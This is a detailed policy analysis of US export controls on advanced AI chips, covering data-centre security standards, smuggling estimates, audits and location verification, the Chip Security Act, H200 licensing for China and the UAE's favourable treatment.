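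On 18 November, a day before the rule took effect, Singapore and the United States agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued trusted access to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). If the arrangements lead to easier terms for Singaporean companies, a data centre in Malaysia could face a stricter review than one in Singapore with the same owners, tenants and chips.

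## Criteria for data-centre security and proof of compliance

The operator of the Singapore data centre could identify every tenant correctly and still employ someone who sells its chips. A common standard therefore also needs requirements for the site, and a way for BIS to check that the operator meets them after the chips arrive. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) points out that US controls apply to the hardware "in perpetuity". A foreign operator may be liable for restricted chips or prohibited users in its building even if they came through a subtenant.

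### The validated end-user model

BIS has written requirements of this kind before. In October 2024 it opened validated end-user status to data centres. The voluntary programme covered "preapproved operators under rigorous compliance measures", according to *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Operators had to describe their security when they applied and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

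In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a list of security duties to the Export Administration Regulations as supplement no. 10 to part 748. BIS gave operators until January 2026 to comply with three of the supplement's paragraphs, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. It also wrote that "there is risk even when the end user is a validated entity" in an allied country with good export controls. That is an argument for applying the same site requirements in Germany and Malaysia, although the 2025 rule let German companies buy chips after signing a certificate.

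The supplement covers six areas. A common standard could include duties like these in each:

| Area | Possible duty | Evidence that an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Only named people may enter rooms with chips | Entry logs and camera recordings |
| Cybersecurity | Tenants cannot reach each other's systems or the operator's controls | Results of an independent break-in test |
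| Staff | Background checks for anyone who can move chips or change a tenant's access | A sample of personnel files |
| Supply chain | A record of each serial number from the factory to the rack | Delivery papers compared with the racks |
| Records | A list of chips, tenants and the tenants' ultimate parents, kept for five years | The list, compared with bills and contracts |
| Inspections | Access for inspectors at short notice | The dates of requests and visits |

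Security requirements are easier to enforce if an inspector can test them. Two inspectors could disagree about whether access control is "adequate", but not about whether the entry log lists everyone who entered on a given day. The requirements should also depend on the site's size, since a hospital with eight GPUs does not need a penetration test every year. One option is to require only records from sites with a total processing performance (TPP) below 12 million, and to apply all the requirements to sites above that threshold.

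No operator had to meet the 2025 duties, and the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule removes the legal basis for the supplement. Validated end-user status is older than that rule and did not depend on it. It is less clear whether a data centre can still apply on the 2024 terms, because the 2025 rule rewrote them. An operator that wants the status would be wise to ask BIS before preparing an application.

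### G42's own framework

Without a public standard, G42 built its own. In a November company release distributed by Medianet (2025), G42 wrote that a "Regulated Technology Environment" would govern its advanced American chips, and that the framework was approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines. According to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 Announces Assurance Framework To Secure Advanced US AI Chips*, the framework includes staff screening, physical and digital access controls, continuous monitoring, logs and the separation of regulated systems from others. The BIS supplement covers much the same areas.

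G42 has since announced an additional system to continuously track where its chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. It also plans "structured engagement channels" with regulators. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica*, the existing controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a public catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency. An organisation has to choose which of these controls to apply and how strictly, so following the catalogue's principles is a weaker commitment than passing an audit against a fixed selection.

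G42 calls its environment a "gold standard". The environment may be very good, but BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads* found no independent, standardised public results on how well its access controls work. Other operators also cannot copy a framework they know only from press releases. If BIS did approve G42's controls, it could publish those that would not reveal weaknesses and accept the same controls from any company.

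### How many chips go astray

The need for proof depends partly on how many chips are diverted. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS working paper by Grunewald and Fist (2025), gives the best-documented estimate. It puts the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. These chips would have made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10 per cent.

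Grunewald and Fist collected the cases that journalists had reported and extrapolated to a total with a probabilistic model that allowed for doubt about the reports. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 GPUs and card listings about 400. If every listing had similar stock, the total would be between 53,000 and 158,000 GPUs. Sellers can exaggerate, and two can advertise the same goods, so Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

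The paper is not quite consistent about its uncertainty. It says the evidence strongly suggests that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, but its range starts at 10,000. In 2023 the same two researchers put the chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 at only 50 per cent. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise, Tavenner cites a newer estimate of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together.

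All such models depend on an assumption about how much smuggling stays hidden. Suppose the known cases add up to 50,000 chips. If investigators and journalists have found half of all smuggling, the total is 100,000, but if they have found a tenth, it is 500,000. Feldgoise says nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

The estimates also don't show how many chips disappeared before delivery and how many left a working data centre. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and better security at the data centre can't protect a chip that never arrives. A common standard would therefore have to start by confirming delivery.

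### Reports and audits

Reports are the cheapest form of proof. BIS already relies on monthly reports from suppliers of American-owned data centres in the five higher-risk countries. Grunewald and Fist propose adding a notice to BIS each time a controlled chip is exported, reexported or sold on. If those notices included serial numbers, BIS could see, for example, if 1,000 chips left a factory but only 940 reached the declared site.

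A report contains only what the company chooses to write, so a front company can send one that looks perfect. False reports are still useful to prosecutors, who then have a false statement to the government and not only an unexplained loss. But BIS must be able to read and compare the reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), attributes much of the bureau's trouble with verification to its small budget and outdated technology.

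Auditors can check the reports against the site by comparing serial numbers with the inventory, reading the entry logs and asking tenants to confirm their contracts. The exporter or operator could pay for the audits, which would spare BIS from staffing them. But an auditor who depends on the operator for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Avellar suggests that BIS accredit independent auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and having them send their findings to the bureau first.

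An auditor can usually detect a large shortfall without examining every chip. Suppose 50 of a site's 1,000 chips are missing and the auditor picks 60 serial numbers at random from the inventory. The chance that all 60 chips are present is about 0.95^60, or just under 5 per cent, so the auditor will find at least one missing chip about 95 times in 100. A sample of 60 would work about as well at a site with 100,000 chips if 5 per cent were missing. The auditor would usually miss a small theft, however. If only five of the 1,000 chips were gone, the chance of finding at least one missing would be about 27 per cent.

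Auditors can also direct a video tour remotely. This costs less than a visit, but Avellar warns that an operator could stage the tour or use AI to fake the video. An audit of either kind shows what was at the site on one day, but little about what tenants did with the chips during the rest of the year.

### Visits by US officials

BIS posts export control officers abroad to visit buyers and check that goods are where they should be. The officers are independent of the operator, and their findings can lead directly to an investigation. Grunewald and Fist counted six officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia in 2025. These officers check exports of every kind, so most data centres in the region cannot expect frequent visits. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

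How much notice operators get before an audit matters as much as how often audits happen. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, and that an operator who knows the date can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound. A common standard could let inspectors arrive within a day or two of giving notice. This would require the host government's consent, because American officials have no right to enter a building in Malaysia, for example, without it.

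### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, shows what checks after a sale can achieve. US officials suspect that it helped move Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed acquired more than 136,000 GPUs, worth up to $4.8 billion, from 2023 onwards, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). That is almost as many as the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024, but nobody has publicly established how many, if any, reached China. As of 11 November 2026, there were no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia (EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026)).

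A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) describes the investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed its chief executive. This visit came about two years after Megaspeed's purchases began. The Justice Department then took the lead. If Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned, its suppliers did not need a licence to deliver chips to Singapore at the time, so BIS had no occasion to ask for security plans before the chips were shipped.

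In a letter to Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) summarised press findings about the case, including near-empty offices and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. The unopened boxes could mean that the building was behind schedule or that somebody meant to resell the chips. The officials knew where the chips were that day, but they would have needed a second visit, with the same list of serial numbers, to find out whether the chips stayed there.

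The case also shows how little the public learns from a check. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Commerce and Justice praised their own work in the joint statement but did not disclose what the agents found in June 2025. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, as CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports. The census could resolve many of the questions if BIS can verify it, but Megaspeed is paying for it, and it comes more than a year after the official visit.

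### Location checks built into chips

A chip could also help to prove its location. In September 2026 CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* compared in-person, video and mail inspections with inventory software and several kinds of electronic location check. It required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

A ping-based check uses the travel time of a signal. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a question, and the chip replies with a signature made from a secret key inside it, so that a different machine cannot answer in its place. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

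200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* kilometres away,

because the signal has to travel in both directions. A reply to a server in Singapore after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is near the server, but a slow one may only mean that the network is busy. A circle with a radius of 500 kilometres around the server includes Singapore and parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so BIS would know that the chip was not in China but not which of the three countries it was in. More servers would narrow the area. Chips that are switched off do not reply. Avellar notes that the method reveals little about chips during shipping and storage, so it would not have helped with the boxes in Malaysia.

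US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments that they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This is practical for a few suspicious deliveries.

Estimates of the cost of ping-based checks have risen. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put it below $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each. Even the upper figure is modest compared with the trade in chips. In one smuggling case that Grunewald and Fist describe, 2,400 H100s sold for $120 million, or $50,000 each, so $12.5 million is the price of 250 chips. The servers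 are only part of the expense, because companies must also write and secure the software, and somebody must investigate chips that fail to respond. CSET calls the total "feasible but non-trivial".

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. CSET compared the two only as ways of finding leads, and it still recommends inspections to follow up on those leads. It proposes that a BIS-certified independent body run the servers, so that chip makers do not police their own customers.

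There is less agreement about how soon the checks could be ready. Major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but Transformer reports that IAPS estimates the checks could take as little as six months if Nvidia can use security features already in its processors. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster cosponsored the bill that would require tracking, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

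The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a location function could give attackers a new way into the systems that depend on the chips. The risk depends on the design. A function that can only respond to timing checks is less dangerous than one that accepts commands from outside.

The second objection, that a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what, is harder to meet with better engineering. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check would give the same result in both cases, and since November 2026 BIS has restricted remote use as well as shipment. An operator would still need reliable tenant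 records and audits to check them.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location proof. Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It covers chips and servers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The Senate bill gave companies 180 days to add location verification and required them to tell Commerce if a chip was diverted, tampered with or in a location its licence did not allow. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a later phase with stronger protections.

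The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is more flexible. As quoted by Rehman, it gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and the mechanism must work only "to the maximum extent practicable". Despite the name, it does not have to be inside the chip. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the choices:

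- periodic on-site audits or inventories
- periodic certificates from a company with headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, that all its chips are accounted for
- ping-based location checks
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

An American company could use the certificate only if Commerce found that it kept continuous and secure control of the chips. A Japanese company with the same control could not use the certificate and would need audits or pings instead. The draft thus repeats the different treatment of the two data centres in Malaysia. A common standard could keep the certificate and drop the condition about headquarters, since Commerce would have to examine the operator's security anyway.

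The administration has been open to location verification. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked Commerce to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features", and in a second letter that October, Cotton (2025) proposed testing them in Malaysia. Congress has also considered relying on informers, who may know things that inspectors cannot see. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower incentive programme at BIS, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

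By July 2026 the Chip Security Act was due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach the act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. The House text followed on 8 December. According to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), it adds requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites Bloomberg's assessment that Congress is on track to pass the measures. If the president signs the bill in December and the committee's deadline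 is still in it, Commerce will have until December 2027 to decide which kinds of proof to accept.

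## How listed conditions become a licensing decision

Whether an operator gets its chips depends on how officials judge the evidence, so even a perfect security audit does not guarantee approval. The best published example is the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips for China and Macau, because BIS set out its conditions in unusual detail.

Meeting every condition moves an exporter's application from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the other departments can still refuse a licence. The exporter gets this review by submitting the required certifications or committing to submit them before export. BIS does not have to confirm the certifications first, though it promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements".

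BIS justified the change as a way to preserve American leadership in AI, and expected the conditions to keep China's computing capabilities below those of the United States. Officials also argued that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

### What the exporter has to show

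| Condition | Who certifies it | Evidence | Can BIS check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Exporter | Specifications | Yes, through the laboratory |
| Earlier sales in the United States | Exporter | Number of units shipped to US customers | Mostly, from sales records |
| No delay for US customers | Exporter | Data on supply, orders and factory capacity | Barely |
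| Exports to China of no more than half of US shipments | Exporter | Shipment totals, measured in TPP | Mostly, from sales and export records |
| No military or blacklisted users | Exporter, relying on the buyer | The buyer's screening procedures and a list of remote users | On paper before export, hardly at all afterwards |
| Physical security | Exporter, relying on the buyer | A description of the site | On paper |
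| Independent test in the United States | Laboratory | A certificate before export | Yes |

A chip must be below both technical limits. AMD's MI325X passes, but it is only 80 points below the limit on total processing performance (TPP), so BIS probably chose that limit with the chip in mind. The exporter must explain any change in the specifications since the chip went on sale. The laboratory that tests the chip picks its own samples and cannot have a financial interest in the sale beyond its fee, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. These checks make the technical limits the most reliable part of the rule.

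Testing in the United States is also a way to collect import duty. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import the chips for testing before it can export them to China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a presidential proclamation of 14 January that put a 25 per cent duty on such imports. CNAS points out that the arrangement may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. An identical chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen remains under a presumption of denial. A common standard meant only to ensure accurate testing could accept results from an independent laboratory in Taiwan.

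**Earlier US sales and the volume limit.** BIS says in its summary of the rule that the policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. The amended regulation does not repeat that date, but its volume limit has a similar effect. The limit is half of a chip's American sales, so it is zero for a chip designed only for China.

The limit also gives exporters a reason to overcount their U.S. sales, since every two chips they record as sold for U.S. use allow them to export one more to China. BIS can compare the totals with customers' purchase records, but it is harder to establish that the chips were "for end use in the United States", because an American buyer may later move its servers abroad.

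**Supply.** The exporter must show that its sales to China will not cause "any delay" for existing or new American orders. It must also certify that they will not divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. CNAS doubts that anyone could credibly promise this, because the H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and packaging as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand.

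BIS cannot see the factories' order books, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026). An American company whose order is late might complain, but a factory has no incentive to report how it divides its capacity. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Council on Foreign Relations), McGuire concludes that a strict reading of the rule would probably block most or all exports, while a loose one would protect nothing. This criticism is too sweeping for chips already in stock, since exporting them delays nobody, but it is fair for newly made chips. BIS could check a narrower condition, for example that no American order for the same chip has waited more than 90 days.

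The exporter must certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. It must also list any intended remote users that are in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will get BIS's permission before giving undisclosed users the weights of models trained on the chips.

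Nearly all of this depends on a Chinese company keeping its word. CNAS considers it unrealistic to expect a company like Alibaba to screen and report its customers when the Communist Party tells it not to, and notes that Chinese law requires firms to assist the military. IAPS adds that BIS has no obvious way to detect someone copying model weights over a network in China. BIS could refuse further sales, but IAPS argues that this would not deter a buyer that had already received hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction.

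Smaller deliveries would give BIS more leverage. A licence could allow 10,000 chips to be shipped at a time and make each batch depend on an inspection of the last. China would have to admit the inspectors, and the inspections still would not reveal who had used the chips remotely.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

On 19 November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a legal power to publish licensing data that BIS normally keeps confidential. BIS approved 879,000 chips for China, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

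EconoTimes lists nine of the approvals, and seven are for exactly 75,000 chips. Applicants could not have predicted that number from the rule, which doesn't mention it. Its repetition suggests that officials applied an unpublished ceiling for each combination of supplier and buyer. Tencent and its subsidiaries received two such approvals, one for Nvidia chips and one for AMD chips.

The AMD figures are also hard to reconcile with the volume limit. Based on CNAS's estimates of American sales, the limit would let AMD export about 31,000 MI325Xs, but the listed approvals for AMD add up to 300,000 chips. If all of those were MI325Xs, AMD would need American sales of 600,000 to export them. AMD may have sold far more at home than CNAS estimated, or some licences may cover other models that have their own limits. BIS may also have approved more than AMD could lawfully ship, since the limit applies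 to exports, not licences.

Four of the approved buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. They account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of the total. McGuire, a former US official, said this cast doubt on whether Commerce had done any serious security review, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, as Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports. Being on the list also doesn't breach any of the January conditions, which rely on the EAR's own definitions of military users. If officials think the list should count, they could add it to the conditions.

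Commerce replied that the rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. This reply explains how an application qualifies for case-by-case review, but not why BIS approved these buyers.

Few of the chips reached China at first. In February a Commerce official told Congress that none had been sold there yet (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). Shipments had begun by July, but Shepardson and Freifeld reported that Kessler described them in testimony as "very few". By then China had its own controls. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries, but most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

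Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is roughly 80,000 chips at about $30,000 each, the price implied by IAPS's estimate of the duty's revenue. Nvidia gave no reason for stopping. The small volume is weak evidence of whether the American conditions worked, because Beijing and Nvidia also restricted the trade.

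### Four ways to decide

BIS could have attached the same conditions to a different kind of decision. The kind of decision affects how long exporters wait, how well they can predict the outcome, and which mistakes officials make.

With **automatic permission**, the exporter checks the conditions and ships. The small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule would have worked this way, and buyers would have had to tell BIS when they had used up their annual allowance (JD Supra's *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands*). This is the fastest option, and the outcome is predictable if the conditions are factual. But BIS discovers a false certificate only after the chips have left. Automatic permission would work badly for a condition such as "no delay for US customers", because the exporter would be judging its own conduct.

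With a **presumption**, the exporter still has to apply. A presumption of approval can make decisions quick, but it can also let weak applications through when officials are short of time. A presumption of denial discourages exporters from applying. When BIS removed the presumption of denial for H200-class chips, it expected 100 more applications a year because companies would see some point in applying.

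In a **scored assessment**, officials award points and compare the total with a pass mark. None of the American chip rules of 2025 and 2026 uses this method. Suppose ownership, tenants, site security, records and inspections are worth 20 points each, and the pass mark is 70. A site that gets zero for tenants and full marks for everything else scores 80 and passes, even though its operator cannot say who uses the chips. BIS could prevent this by setting a minimum for each item, but with enough minimums the assessment becomes a checklist. Scores would be more useful for deciding which sites to inspect first.

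**Open case-by-case review** lets officials use everything they know, including a secret warning about a buyer whose paperwork looks perfect. It is usually the slowest method and the hardest to predict. Two officials can also reach different decisions on the same facts, and the rejected applicant may never find out. The 75,000-chip approvals suggest that officials may respond by adopting rules of thumb, which make decisions more consistent but don't help applicants unless BIS publishes them.

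Suppose 1,000 buyers apply, and 20 are fronts with false papers. Automatic permission lets all 20 through. A review that catches 80 per cent of the fronts but also refuses 5 per cent of the honest buyers stops 16 fronts and turns away 49 honest buyers. Stopping those fronts probably doesn't justify turning away that many honest buyers when the orders are for eight GPUs, but it may well when they are for 5,000. It therefore makes sense to use automatic permission for small orders and closer review for large ones.

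### Three invented deployments

An American cloud company wants 5,000 GB300s, or 300 million TPP, for a data centre in Malaysia. It will rent 150 of them to a Chinese-owned retailer. A state-backed Saudi company wants the same number of chips for a data centre in Riyadh, with the same security and tenants. A public university in Brazil wants 64 H200s, about 1 million TPP, for medical research.

**Under the law of December 2026**, the American company needs no licence because it is American-owned, provided that its supplier files the required reports. Its Chinese-owned tenant stays below the threshold for remote access. BIS does not review the site's security before the chips arrive.

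The Saudi company needs a licence for even one chip. Saudi Arabia is in Country Group D:4, and Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule restored the earlier licence requirement for that group. The exclusion for American-owned buyers covers only the five added countries, so an American cloud company would need a licence in Riyadh too. Approval is possible, since in November 2025 Commerce approved tens of thousands of chips, worth an estimated $1 billion, for Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power*. But the security conditions attached to those approvals remain unpublished.

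The university also needs a licence, because Brazil is on the list of five and the university is not American-owned. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let it buy 26 times as much computing power in a year without a licence.

Under common criteria, the results could be quite different. The table below illustrates this with invented limits and deadlines, and is not law or an official proposal. Its criteria would apply to all buyers in countries outside D:5 and Macau where at least some buyers need a licence today. Linked sites would count as one site.

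| Site's total after delivery | Conditions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 million TPP | The buyer certifies who owns it and lists its chips | Automatic permission, with notice to BIS |
| More than 12 million and up to 1 billion TPP | The same, plus a passed security audit, a tenant list for BIS and the host government's consent to inspections | Presumption of approval, with an answer in 30 days |
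| More than 1 billion TPP | The same as for the middle group | Case-by-case review, with written reasons |
| Any size, if the buyer has a parent in D:5 or Macau, or will rent more than 12 million TPP to such companies | Today's requirements | Today's review policy |

If an applicant failed a condition, BIS would have to tell it which one. The three deployments would then come out as follows:

| Deployment | Law of December 2026 | Illustrative common table |
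|---|---|---|
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No licence | Presumption of approval after an audit |
| State-backed company in Saudi Arabia | Licence, on unpublished security terms | Presumption of approval after an audit |
| University in Brazil | Licence | Automatic permission |

The American company would lose its head start. It would have to pay for an audit and wait up to 30 days for BIS, and it would probably object that American authorities can already investigate it at home. BIS would learn about the Chinese-owned retailer before delivery and could see whether it was also renting elsewhere. If the audit found that one tenant could reach another's systems, the company would have to fix the problem before its supplier could ship, which is not required today.

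The Saudi company would gain a published target, but the host government's consent means less when that government also backs the buyer. The government could promise access and withdraw it once the chips arrived. Splitting the order into batches would reduce this risk because BIS could stop the next delivery. If the company instead ordered 20,000 GB300s, totaling 1.2 billion TPP, officials would review the case individually.

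The university would benefit most, but the automatic limit would have the same weakness as the small-order exception in the AI Diffusion Rule. A smuggler with ten shell companies could order 200 GB300s through each. Someone who finds that risk unacceptable could lower the automatic limit to 3.2 million TPP, and the university would still qualify.

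## How a common baseline would work with bilateral deals

In the illustrative table, a Saudi operator and an American one are treated the same if they pass the same audit. But governments negotiating with Washington also offer other things, such as investments in American data centres or help in a war. The designers of a common baseline therefore have to decide which of its conditions a deal may change. The United Arab Emirates is the best test case, because its deal has gone from a political announcement to a published regulation.

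### From the May 2025 framework to the first chips

The framework that the two governments agreed during President Trump's visit in May 2025 did not authorise any exports. AI chips still needed a licence to go to the Emirates because the country was in Country Group D:4. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) describes how slowly the licences came. G42, the Emirati company at the centre of the plans, had sought 100,000 chips a year in earlier discussions. HUMAIN, its Saudi counterpart, had publicised a figure of 600,000 over three years.

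On 19 November 2025 Commerce allowed each company to buy up to 35,000 GB300s. At 60,000 TPP per chip, each allowance comes to 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let the whole country receive under ordinary licences in three years. The Middle East Institute memo still calls the sale modest, because a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, G42's allowance would have filled about 7 per cent of the first gigawatt planned for Abu Dhabi.

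Besides setting its unpublished security requirements, Commerce reportedly pressed the Emirates to fulfil their investment pledges before it authorised the sales, according to Just Security. The State Department hinted at worries about sensitive technology, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei. Outsiders could not tell how much each factor mattered, so they could not have known whether Commerce would approve the chips if G42 met every security requirement but Emirati investments lagged.

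Starting with 35,000 chips would have been a sensible way to test G42's security, but by July 2026 the company had received only a "first batch" of undisclosed size. Commerce then dropped the licence requirement for G42 altogether, despite having little experience of how well the company protected the chips.

### What the July 2026 rule says

BIS moved the Emirates from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group that gets the most generous licence exceptions and includes many NATO members. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that BIS widened access to licence exceptions but did not remove the licence requirements. This contradicts news reports that described AI hardware as licence-free for the Emirates, and Just Security's statement that Commerce had "lifted restrictions" on chip exports.

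*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, is quite restrictive for AI chips. BIS kept the licence requirement for the country as a whole and exempted a delivery only if the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities. Some of these entities can also use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception that covers certain military items, satellites, and equipment for oil production or nuclear power.

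| Buyer in the Emirates | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under STA |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No |
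| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only if BIS adds them to the list | Only if BIS adds them to the list |

The first three rows are the rule's three categories of approved entity. Approval for government agencies does not cover their contractors. The Ministry of Defense can import GB300s, but if it hires an unlisted company to use them, that company is an unapproved end user and the exemption no longer applies.

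The American category lists eight companies by name instead of setting a test that any American company could pass. Anthropic and the smaller American cloud companies are not on the list and have to ask BIS to add them. In Malaysia, however, the November rule exempts every American-owned buyer from needing a licence if its supplier files reports.

Just Security is right about the two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. The rule sets no limit on how many chips they may receive, and the published text contains none of the security conditions attached to the 2025 approvals. The entry for G42 does not require the company to keep up the controls it has built for its American chips.

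#### "Become U.S. companies"

The authorisation for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two companies would have to apply for approval if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define the phrase.

This could mean that G42 registers a new parent company in Delaware that its present owners control, moves its headquarters to the United States, or sells shares to Americans. The last is closest to what Emirati officials have reportedly promised, a company "mostly owned by U.S. investors". But if thousands of American investors held 51 per cent and one Emirati shareholder held the rest, the Emirati shareholder would probably still control the company.

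The difference also matters outside the Emirates. If G42 moved its headquarters to Texas, it would appear to qualify for the American exemption in Malaysia and the other four countries that BIS added in November, on the same terms as Microsoft. A condition negotiated with one government would have changed G42's position in five other countries. A common standard could prevent this by using one definition of an American company everywhere, based on who controls it.

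#### MGX and new applicants

BIS mentioned MGX in one sentence of its explanation of the rule but did not list it in the regulation. Morgan Lewis therefore advises exporters that sales involving MGX still need a licence. "Favourably review" sounds like a presumption of approval, but it is not one of the usual review policies. BIS did not say what would rebut the presumption, or why MGX should get it when other Emirati investors do not.

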